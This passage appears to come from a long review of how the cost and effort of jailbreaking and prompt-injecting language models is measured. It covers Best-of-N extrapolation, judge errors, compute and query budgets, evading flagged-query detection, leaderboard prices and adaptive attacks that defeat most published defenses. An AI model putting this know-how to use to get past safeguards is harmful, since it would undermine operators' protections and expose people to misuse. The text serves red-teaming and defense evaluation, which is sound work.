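Longer extrapolations are far less stable because the exponent is $1/\alpha$. For the attack with an $\alpha$ of 0.16, which reached 75% after 1,000 attempts, the formula gives a 95% budget of about 22 million attempts per request. If $\alpha$ were 0.15, a difference that could come from rounding, the budget would double to 44 million. A published Budget@95% should therefore be reported with a confidence interval and the largest budget actually tested.

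### Forecasting the most effective prompt

All these models cover repeated attempts at a fixed list of requests. A developer may instead worry that one of a hundred thousand different user prompts will work reliably, and that testing a thousand prompts may not find it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, approached this problem with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

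They first measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that fails in an ordinary test may still have a probability of one in a thousand, and this carries information that a plain "failed" does not. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, which stretches out the range of very small values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel, for which the score reached by the top $1/n$ of prompts rises in a straight line with $\log n$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, the threshold $Q(n)$ for the top $1/n$ of prompts satisfies

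$$-\log Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-d},$$

where $A$ and $d$ come from the fitted line. The equation looks like the Best-of-N curve, but here $n$ counts different prompts, and $Q(n)$ estimates how well the best of them works.

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

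The choice of tail made a large difference. For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to all the probabilities instead of only the top ten. It underestimated the worst prompt's probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. When they forecast what fraction of prompts would exceed a given probability, the Gumbel forecasts were wrong by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the log-normal ones by between 3.3 and 4. Both methods started from the same measurements, so the assumption made about unseen prompts can change a forecast by a factor of about a thousand.

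For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword. This takes little compute but is only loosely related to whether the model gives useful help. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling and counted responses that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the sample size, and the prompts in the forecast and the test came from the same source. The simulated attackers did not react to the model.

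### Requests that can never succeed

Under a Beta distribution every request has some chance above zero, so the success rate must approach 100% if the attacker keeps going. Some requests may really be impossible for a given attack, perhaps because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues show how to include them. If a fraction $\pi$ of requests can never succeed, the curve becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx (1-\pi)\left(1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}\right),$$

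and it levels off at $1-\pi$.

A small test can hardly distinguish impossible requests from very hard ones. A request with a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt will remain unbroken after 100 attempts 99% of the time, and a run of failures can only put an upper limit on that chance. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. In the earlier example, 9% of requests were unbroken after 91 attempts. If those requests are hard, as the Beta distribution describes, 0.09% of all requests will be unbroken after 10,000 attempts, but if they are impossible, the figure will still be 9%.

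Determining which forecast is better requires more attempts at the requests that are hardest to break, and the result holds only up to the number of attempts made. The adaptive sampling that Kazdan and colleagues recommend is useful for this. Claims that an attack will "eventually" break every request lack such evidence, because they depend entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution of success probabilities near zero.

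### Attackers who learn and defenders who respond

Kazdan and colleagues state that their method assumes independent attempts with fixed chances of success, which excludes adaptive jailbreaking. The other models here have the same limitation. A real attacker reads the refusals, which may reveal information about the safeguards, and changes approach.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success on each of the first 500 attempts, then learns something about the defense and has a 50% chance on each attempt after that. Someone who measured the early chance perfectly would forecast a 40% chance of at least one success in 510 attempts, but the true chance is 99.9%. Fitting the early data more carefully would not correct the forecast, because those data were all collected before the attacker's chance of success changed.

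Hughes and colleagues measured how much a better method can reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Their plain attack needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combining it with another known technique reduced this to 274. A universal jailbreak would have a still larger effect because it would break most of the remaining requests together, whereas the mathematical models treat each request separately.

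Defenders can bend the curve the other way. Imagine that after every failed attempt the operator bans the attacker with probability $d$, and that the attacker cannot return. The chance of ever succeeding is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

If each failure carries a 1% chance of a ban, an attack that works once in a thousand attempts has only a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban. Without bans, it would eventually succeed. An attack with a 10% chance per attempt still succeeds before a ban 92% of the time. Bans are therefore most effective against attacks that need many attempts, which are also the attacks these curves describe best. But an attacker with a supply of new accounts can undo much of the effect.

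A developer may also patch or replace the model during an attack. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to one version of one system, and the mathematics does not imply that they apply to the next version.

### Judge errors at large numbers of attempts

Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts only 0.1% of failed attempts. If its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success in a run of 1,000 failed attempts is

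$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

In 63% of such runs, the tester would report a jailbreak that never happened.

False successes also change the shape of the curve. If the judge accepts a fraction $f$ of failed attempts and misses a fraction $m$ of real successes, the apparent chance per attempt is

$$p' = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Missed successes only stretch the curve of failure rate against attempts: if a judge misses 15% of successes, each one takes about 18% more attempts to find. False successes change the curve's shape. If the judge wrongly marks a fraction $f$ of failed attempts as successes, every request, even an impossible one, appears to have at least roughly an $f$ chance of success per attempt. A power law depends on some requests having much smaller chances than this, so beyond about $1/f$ attempts the apparent failure rate instead falls exponentially towards zero. The two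 kinds of error therefore do not cancel out, even when they are equally common.

Real judges make far more than one error in a thousand. The judge in FAR.AI's tests, which accepted 2.3% of failed attempts, would have an even chance of reporting at least one false success after 30 failed attempts. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long jailbreak conversations, compared its judge with human labels on 300 samples and estimated 12% false positives and 15% false negatives. At a 12% false positive rate, ten failed attempts would produce at least one false success 72% of the time. These calculations probably exaggerate the problem for plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Errors also tend to cluster on certain requests and styles of answer, so they are not fully independent.

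Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly sent Llama 2-7B the same requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% according to one of their judges and 50% according to the other, but about 42% when they informally reviewed the answers by hand. Repetition alone therefore got harmful answers to a good share of the requests, but more than half of the successes counted by the first judge were false.

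Researchers disagree about how much of the reported benefit of repeated sampling remains after correcting for the judge's mistakes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that were really harmful. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sampling remained highly effective after a similar correction, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers. The number of accepted answers per run could explain much of the disagreement, since a judge is less likely to be wrong about all of ten accepted answers than about a single one among hundreds.

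Many judges give varying verdicts on identical text, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the judge several times about the same answer and counting a jailbreak only if every verdict agrees. This filters out random errors, but not those of a judge that consistently mistakes a certain kind of harmless answer for a harmful one.

Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand, which deals with both kinds of false success but introduces another distortion. Their program stopped working on a request once the judge accepted an answer. If a reviewer later rejected that answer, the request counted as unbroken even though it had not received its full 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues attribute the apparent plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this. They also report a final success rate of 94% for Meta's 8B model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues describe every request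 to it as broken. The judge's errors may therefore account for some of that model's departure from the power law.

A similar caveat applies to the accuracy of the newer forecasts, because Feng and colleagues compared them with the verdicts of automated judges. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. The method predicted both to within 1.2 percentage points.

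## Experiments that vary queries, computing power and money

The mathematical models of repeated attempts count every attempt as one unit of effort, whether it takes one short message or hours on the attacker's own computer. This is good enough for extending one attack's curve, but no use for comparing different attacks or working out whether anybody could afford them. In the summer of 2026, research groups published comparisons in computation, calls to the target and dollars. The choice of unit often changes which attack seems to take the least effort.

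### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count every arithmetic operation that an attack uses, on all the models involved. A language model with $N$ parameters (its weights) that processes $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words) performs roughly

$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes a 250-token answer therefore uses about 4 trillion.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. A template attack uses ready-made wording, so each step only requires the computation to generate the target's answer and judge it. A rewriting attack also runs a second language model, which adds computation. A gradient attack uses the target's weights to guide its search, and each step takes about as much computation as 131 extra passes of a short text through the target.

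For every budget from one to ten steps, they recorded the share of requests broken and the average number of operations spent per request. Plotting the first against the second gives what they call a risk-compute curve, which is an effort curve with computation on the horizontal axis. They summarize it with the compute to 50% risk,

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\right\},$$

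where $\lambda$ is the number of steps allowed, $\hat{R}$ the share of requests broken and $\bar{C}$ the average operations per request. If the attack never breaks half the requests within ten steps, the value is infinite.

This average includes the operations used on requests where the attack never succeeded. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on evaluating multi-turn attacks, gives the effort per success as the average effort per request divided by the success rate. At 50% risk, each success therefore took about twice as many operations as the published figure.

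The study tested ten open models on 200 requests from HarmBench, repeating each test ten times. The table gives results for seven of them. Each cell shows the success rate after ten steps, then the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations. The three Tulu rows show the same 8-billion-parameter model after successive stages of training.

| Target model | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Gradient attack |
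|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99%; 8.2 | 99%; 15.5 | 99%; 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 94%; 22.8 | 97%; 38.9 | 73%; 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, after example-based training | 50%; 52.4 | 42%; never | 31%; never |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 67%; 40.9 | 75%; 79.9 | 52%; 521.2 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 90%; 25.7 | 79%; 72.4 | 54%; 503.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86%; 21.2 | 98%; 31.3 | 36%; never |
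| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 83%; 24.5 | 75%; 44.8 | 67%; 189.0 |

All three attacks broke 99% of requests to the smallest model, but the gradient attack used 2.4 times as much computation as the template attack to break half of them. On Tulu 3, the template attack broke 50% of requests to the first version, and the gradient attack broke 52% of requests to the second. The gradient attack needed ten times as much computation for nearly the same success rate, a difference that a table of success rates would not show.

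Attacks can also take less effort as a model's training continues. By the last stage of Tulu 3's training, the template attack broke 90% of requests, up from half, with half the computation. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to break with the rewriting attack but much easier to break with the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained adversarial prompts in ordinary language but no strings like those a gradient attack produces.

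Their conclusion about model size is weaker. The compute to 50% risk for the gradient attack rose 20-fold from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, which they read as a real gain in resistance. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so by the formula each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute. An attack that took the same number of steps on both models would therefore show about a 15-fold increase. The fall in the success rate, from 99% to 73%, is better evidence that the larger model resists the attack.

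The absolute totals are also inconsistent with the formula. The judge has 8 billion parameters and read at least about 1,800 tokens per verdict, which takes about 29 trillion operations by the formula. Ten of the published values for 50% risk are lower than that, although the stated computation for every step includes a verdict. Either the formula or the totals must leave something out, so the order of the attacks is more reliable than the ratios between their totals.

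None of the three attacks took enough computing time to deter an attacker. The gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours to run on 200 requests with a single graphics card, or one to three minutes per request. The other two took 9 to 18 seconds per request. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test closed frontier models or attacks adapted to a defense.

Ten steps is also a short search. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) continued its attack until it succeeded on every request to each of 40 models. On 31 of them, the median request took fewer than ten rounds. But the hardest request took from 6 to 926 rounds, depending on the model. With a cap of ten rounds, the test would have counted many of those hardest requests as safe.

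The computation also doesn't include anyone's time. The template attack takes so little computation because other people had already written and published the templates. Someone who had to invent them would have spent most of the effort before the first query.

### Calls to the target

Operations are a poor unit for closed models, because outsiders don't know how many parameters the models have. *Fair ASR* adds that two attacks with equal computation can make very different numbers of calls to the target, and those calls are what use up rate limits and attract the operator's attention. Its protocol therefore gives every attack the same number of calls to the target and counts calls to the attacker's own helper model separately.

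The researchers re-ran 11 published attacks on five models, with up to 100 calls to the target model per request. On Llama-3.1-8B, which attack did best depended on the number of calls. With one call, a ready-made template succeeded on 62% of HarmBench requests. Within five calls, an automated search called TAP succeeded on 60.5%, while Best-of-N, which sends random variations of a request, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%.

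Judge errors build up over many answers, so they could explain some of Best-of-N's late gain, though they less easily explain the template's early lead.

An attack's success depends on the target model as well as the attacker's budget. One automated method succeeded on 98% of requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but on none to one of OpenAI's open models. More elaborate attacks did not reliably do better. Best-of-N, which needs no helper model, had an average success rate of 81.3% across the five targets and beat six of the seven attacks that use one.

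The average number of calls can mislead when attacks differ in how often they fail. TAP used 40.3 calls per request on average and Best-of-N used 42.5, so TAP looks slightly more efficient. Dividing these averages by the attacks' success rates, as *TRACE* does, gives about 57 calls per success for TAP and 52 for Best-of-N. Both measures also depend on the cap, because a request on which the attack fails counts as 100 calls and would count as 1,000 if the cap were 1,000.

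The most effective attack in the comparison, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 98.7% of requests with an average of 3.9 target calls. It works through many drafts with its helper model before contacting the target. An attacker who fears detection would accept the extra drafting, because it happens on a machine that the target's operator can't see. An attacker short of computing power might prefer a method with more target calls and fewer drafts. None of the attacks that use a helper model needed both the fewest target calls and the fewest drafts, so *Fair ASR* reports the two counts separately.

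### Queries that raise an alarm

Even calls to the same target don't all cost the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied attacks on image filters, such as those that keep forbidden pictures off a social network. A user can upload a thousand holiday photographs without consequences. A handful of uploads that the filter recognizes as forbidden may end in a suspended account. They call these flagged queries and propose the cost

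$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $c_0$ is the small cost of each one, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts those that the filter catches and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of being caught.

Earlier researchers had tried only to reduce the total number of queries. The original attack of this kind needed over 100,000, and later versions cut that by a factor of ten to a thousand. Debenedetti and colleagues measured five of these attacks and found that the filter would have flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries. One of the most query-efficient attacks typically needed 1,752 queries, of which the filter would have flagged 953. A platform that suspends accounts after a few violations would have stopped that attack near its start.

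The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. Repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining floors takes far fewer drops than climbing one floor at a time, but it breaks many eggs instead of one. Attackers face the same choice between making few queries and setting off few alarms.

The number of extra queries that attacks need to avoid flags varies widely. For one type of image change, the stealthier version of an attack cut flags by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 and needed 2.1 to 3.4 times more harmless-looking queries. For another type, the stealthiest attack cut flags by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times more harmless-looking queries. At the most favorable of those figures, the attack with 953 flags would avoid about 420 of them but need about 279,000 more harmless-looking queries. That is worthwhile only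 if a flag is at least 660 times as bad for the attacker as a harmless-looking query. Debenedetti and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 1,000 and consider it realistic where a flag is likely to get an account closed.

They recommend publishing both counts so readers can apply the prices that fit their own system. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) developed the idea further with attacks that can adjust to any ratio between the two prices.

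Jailbreak researchers have mostly not followed that advice. *Fair ASR* counts all target calls together, and Menon and Cheng's discount for late successes treats every extra call alike. But language model operators treat flagged users differently. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) that accounts that reach a risk threshold may face closer review, tighter blocking or a ban.

Including the price of replacing banned accounts could greatly raise the estimated cost of an attack. Suppose, for example, that a query costs 2 cents, the operator bans an account after ten flags, and a replacement account costs $5. Each flag then adds 50 cents, or 25 times the price of the query. An attack with 40 flagged queries would cost 80 cents counting only queries, as is usual, and $20.80 with the accounts included. If the operator also checks identity documents, it may be impossible to put a dollar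 figure on a flag.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 is the most detailed attempt to price jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues tested the commercial models Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They collected 67 known techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques combine into over 100 million valid attacks, from which the team drew 1,000 variants at random. An experienced red-teamer specified 500 more.

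The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five domains. Half are technical questions that paid specialists reviewed, and the other half are simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose. An answer counts as a success only if it passes three automated checks: it complies with the request, is relevant to the attacker's goal, and contains at least half of the harmful content on a list prepared for that request.

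Running 1,500 variants on every request to every model would have been too expensive, so the team tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

1. Each variant faces 8 requests and must succeed on at least 4.
2. Survivors face 24 new requests and must succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining variants face all 72 requests. Those that succeed on at least 75% count as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain.

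The first stage discards few good variants. If the 8 requests were a random draw, a variant that works 75% of the time would have about a 97% chance of passing.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost per jailbreak found | Modelled cost of finding one (median of five domains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 |
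| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the automated checks missed real jailbreaks far more often than they counted failed attempts as successes. At the checks' overall error rates, a variant would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75% on average. In biology, the checks missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks, so a variant that worked every time would score only 67% on average and would usually fail the test.

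The checks may partly explain why Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreaks on any of the four models. They can't fully explain it, because the same checks passed ten expert variants in biology on Grok 4.3, the previous version. The sample is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%. The researchers argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, which seems right, but the comparison between domains is much less reliable.

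### Expert selection and random search

The expert's advantage on Grok 4.5 also held on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the share of universal variants rose from 1.8% to 46%. A larger share of the expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains. The expert had to spread the 500 variants evenly over the main types of attack and did not tailor them to any model, so an attacker with a single target could presumably do even better. The figures in the table do not include the expert's time.

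Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of the expert and random variants had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert variant evidently exploited the same weaknesses as the random search but wasted fewer attempts. A developer can therefore use a random search to find the weakest domains without a specialist.

Neither the expert nor the random search found anything on the other two models, so skill made no visible difference there. With 500 variants and no feedback from the target, the experiment can't show whether the expert was close to succeeding.

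### Two different prices

The team calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its total spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each average by that number gives total spending of about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An average of this kind is a fair estimate of the cost for someone who wants 63 jailbreaks, but most attackers need only one. Many of the 63 also share most of their techniques, so they are not all separate discoveries. Suppose that two models each have ten jailbreaks, but the first model's ten are all small variations on one idea. An attacker who tries unrelated ideas will take longer to find a weakness in the first model, even though the average cost is the same for both.

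Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled the expected spending of an attacker who stops at the first confirmed universal jailbreak. This attacker tries a random variant on 8 requests. If it works on at least half of them, the attacker continues to a total of 103 requests, enough to be reasonably sure that the variant meets the 75% standard. Otherwise the attacker moves on to another variant. The expected cost is

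$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\bigl[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\bigr]\cdot\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot r.$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one try, $K_1 = 8$ and $K = 103$ are the sizes of the quick screen and the full test, and $\bar{s}$ is the share of variants that pass the screen. $V$ is the number of variants in the pool, and $w_v$ is the probability that variant $v$ passes both tests, so the attacker expects to go through $V/\sum_v w_v$ variants. The redundancy factor $r$ is 1 if the successful variants have nothing in common and grows as they become more alike.

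With made-up inputs, suppose a try costs $0.02 and one variant in ten passes the screen. The attacker then makes an average of $8 + 0.1 \times 95 = 17.5$ tries per variant, which costs $0.35. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 50 variants, the total cost is $17.50. A redundancy factor of 2 doubles it to $35.

For the real models, the estimates in the four domains where universal jailbreaks were found ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average cost per jailbreak found can be very different from the modelled cost of finding the first one. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24, while the modelled cost of finding the first jailbreak is $206.

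The launch post also describes $58 as enough to obtain harmful information in every domain. The technical report supports a narrower claim, that $58 was the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

The modelled prices depend heavily on the method of attack. An attacker who skips the quick screen and gives every variant the full test would pay a median of $925 for Grok 4.5 instead of $164, and $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of $393. Timm and colleagues varied each of their main assumptions, and the ranking of the models never changed.

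All of these prices also assume free use of FAR.AI's toolkit. *AutoRISE* (2026), in which an AI agent develops the attack strategies, gives an idea of what building an automated attack might cost. Its two runs took about 15 hours and $116 in model fees, and testing each further model cost $1 to $3. More than half of the fees paid for judging the answers. The $116 excludes the salaries of the people who designed the system, which must have been far larger. Once such a tool is public, though, later attackers pay only the $1 to $3 per model.

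### The bound of $14,000

The formula doesn't work for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because no variants succeeded and it would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with an upper limit from the rule of three. If $n$ independent trials all fail, the chance of success per trial is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, at most 3 variants in 1,000 are likely to be universal, so a random search would need at least 334 variants on average. Timm and colleagues convert this into a cost and say that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,200.

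The rule of three limits only the average, so an individual attacker may still be lucky. If 3 variants in 1,000 were universal, one attacker in ten would find one within the first 35 they tried.

The dollar figure is also hard to reproduce. At 8 tries each, 334 variants take about 2,700 tries, so $14,200 works out to more than $5 per try. Tries on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have been expensive, but the same bound appears for Grok 4.5 in biology, where the price can be checked. The random search on Grok cost about $3,650 for at least 40,000 tries, or at most about 9 cents each. At 9 cents a try and 17.5 tries per variant, 334 variants would cost about $530.

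A redundancy factor of around 27 would close that gap, but the factor measures how similar the successful variants are, and no variants succeeded here. The bound is also identical in all twelve combinations of model and domain without a universal jailbreak. It is the same with or without the quick screen, even though using the screen should change the cost severalfold. The bound looks like a common ceiling built into the method rather than a measured cost for any particular model.

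This affects FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. The launch post compares an average of $58 per jailbreak found with a modelled limit of $14,000. Comparing modelled medians gives a ratio of at least 87 for Grok 4.5 if the ceiling is right, and much less if it is not. The underlying counts are more convincing because they don't depend on assumptions about prices. The same 1,500 variants produced 448 universal jailbreaks on one model and none on another.

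Even a correct bound would apply only to the kind of attack the team sampled, which is a random combination of known techniques, fixed in advance. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave said the leaderboard was not meant to be the hardest possible test.

There is direct evidence that other attackers did better. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds before release and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked through long, multi-step tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six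 hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI also found nothing on that model with its 1,500 variants.

These results are compatible with the leaderboard. AISI's testers could adapt their attacks as they went, and on GPT-5.6 Sol they could see how the safeguards had classified each attempt, which an ordinary attacker can't. FAR.AI also tested the released version, after OpenAI's fixes. But the results do show that $14,000 isn't the minimum for every attacker, since a few hours of a specialist's time costs far less.

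OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks also suggests that converting one kind of effort into another is unreliable. The company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 data-center chip to run automated attacks against GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 per hour, this would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's bound. The best universal jailbreak it found let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the same model without a jailbreak or any blocking. The figure fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. AISI's specialists, who had a privileged view of the safeguards, were still finding universal jailbreaks within hours.

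## Experiments that vary adaptation, access and attacker capability

FAR.AI's fixed attacks failed on GPT-5.6 Sol while AISI's adaptive attacks succeeded, but AISI's specialists also had better access and perhaps more skill. Other researchers have varied adaptation, access and attacker capability more or less separately.

### Static and adaptive attacks on the same defenses

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add instructions to the prompt, while others train the model on known attacks, use a separate filter, or rely on a check that the attacker presumably doesn't know about. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The team verified the attacks by hand because its automated attackers sometimes learned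 to score highly without succeeding.

The table gives results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as an agent on simulated office and travel tasks. The static attack is a single ready-made template. The adaptive attack is an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario. The median covers only the scenarios where the adaptive attack succeeded.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
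|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The static results barely predict the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues ran the same tests on three other models, for a total of 32 combinations of model and defense, including models with no defense. The template never worked in 12 of these combinations, but the adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 89% of scenarios in those same 12.

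A larger static test would not have helped. The template failed in all 80 test scenarios, which puts its true success rate below about 4%, with 95% confidence. That limit may well be correct, but it applies only to the template. The fitted curves for repeated attempts have the same weakness, because they assume that the attacker doesn't learn.

Defense designers can also study public attack collections, and some train their models on them. A low attack success rate on a collection may then mean only that the defense has learned those attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

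Progress during an adaptive attack can be sudden. Against the Data Sentinel defense, an automated attacker scored poorly at first. Midway through its training, it found a few prompts that partly worked, then quickly refined them into a successful attack. Extrapolating from the early attempts would have led to a forecast of continued failure.

Google DeepMind's tests of its own model show the same gap. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection. A set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the team developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario.

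Adapting an attack does not always improve it. In a separate test of eight defenses and three attack methods, the adaptive version did worse than the static one in 8 of the 24 cases. Shi and colleagues suspect that in those cases the defense made the feedback to the adaptive search less useful but did not stop the attacks themselves. A careful tester would therefore run both static and adaptive attacks.

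### People against the same targets

Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 40 challenges, participants tried to make an AI agent take an unwanted action. The organisers did not tell them whether a defense was in place. Participants beat every challenge.

The team could compare people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. But the human result combines attempts by up to several hundred people, while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

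The contest's success rate per submission is a poor measure of effort. Shorter attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to resubmit shortened versions of attacks that already worked. Others may have submitted many entries that had little chance of working. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting, compared with 28.8% without any defense, but Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the attackers' task easier.

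### Whether to limit the attacker's budget

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. They wanted to know whether each defense works, and they state that they did not aim to study how hard it is to break.

This is the usual approach in computer security. If the attacker knows the design and can afford the computation, a good result reflects the strength of the defense instead of the attacker's lack of money. Cryptographers do rely on attacks needing too much computation, but they mean more than any existing technology can provide. Nasr and colleagues object to treating a defense as comparably secure because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips. Their position is most convincing for attacks that people can share. Once somebody has published a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort, so the budget that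 matters is that of the most determined attacker anywhere.

Shi and colleagues put more weight on cost. They note that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings, so most useful defenses work by making attacks harder and more expensive. A developer who ignores cost can't choose between them. Attackers who have to try harder may also give defenders more chances to detect them. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 still succeeded 94.6% of the time despite its training, but adding a written warning to the prompt reduced that to 6.2%. A better-funded attacker might defeat that combination too, but that wouldn't make the two systems equally weak.

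Seven people signed both papers, so these are hardly two opposing camps.

The measurements in the table are useful on either view. Spotlighting raised the median effort from 13 queries to 14, so it did not even make attacks much harder. PIGuard raised the median to 46 queries and withstood the whole search in 29% of scenarios. It also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half, which a developer might find unacceptable.

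The median was at most 110 queries in each of the 32 combinations. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large budget, but one with a fairly small budget could have afforded most of the successful searches. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to develop a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. The choice of budget matters more for systems that resist skilled, adaptive attackers for hours or days. Even for those systems, the accuracy of a cost estimate depends on the quality of the attack used, and a static test can overestimate the cost of a successful attack.

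### What each response reveals

After every attempt on a filter, the automated searches received its verdict and confidence score, which ordinary users rarely see. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to calculate how many fewer queries attackers need when they have this kind of extra information.

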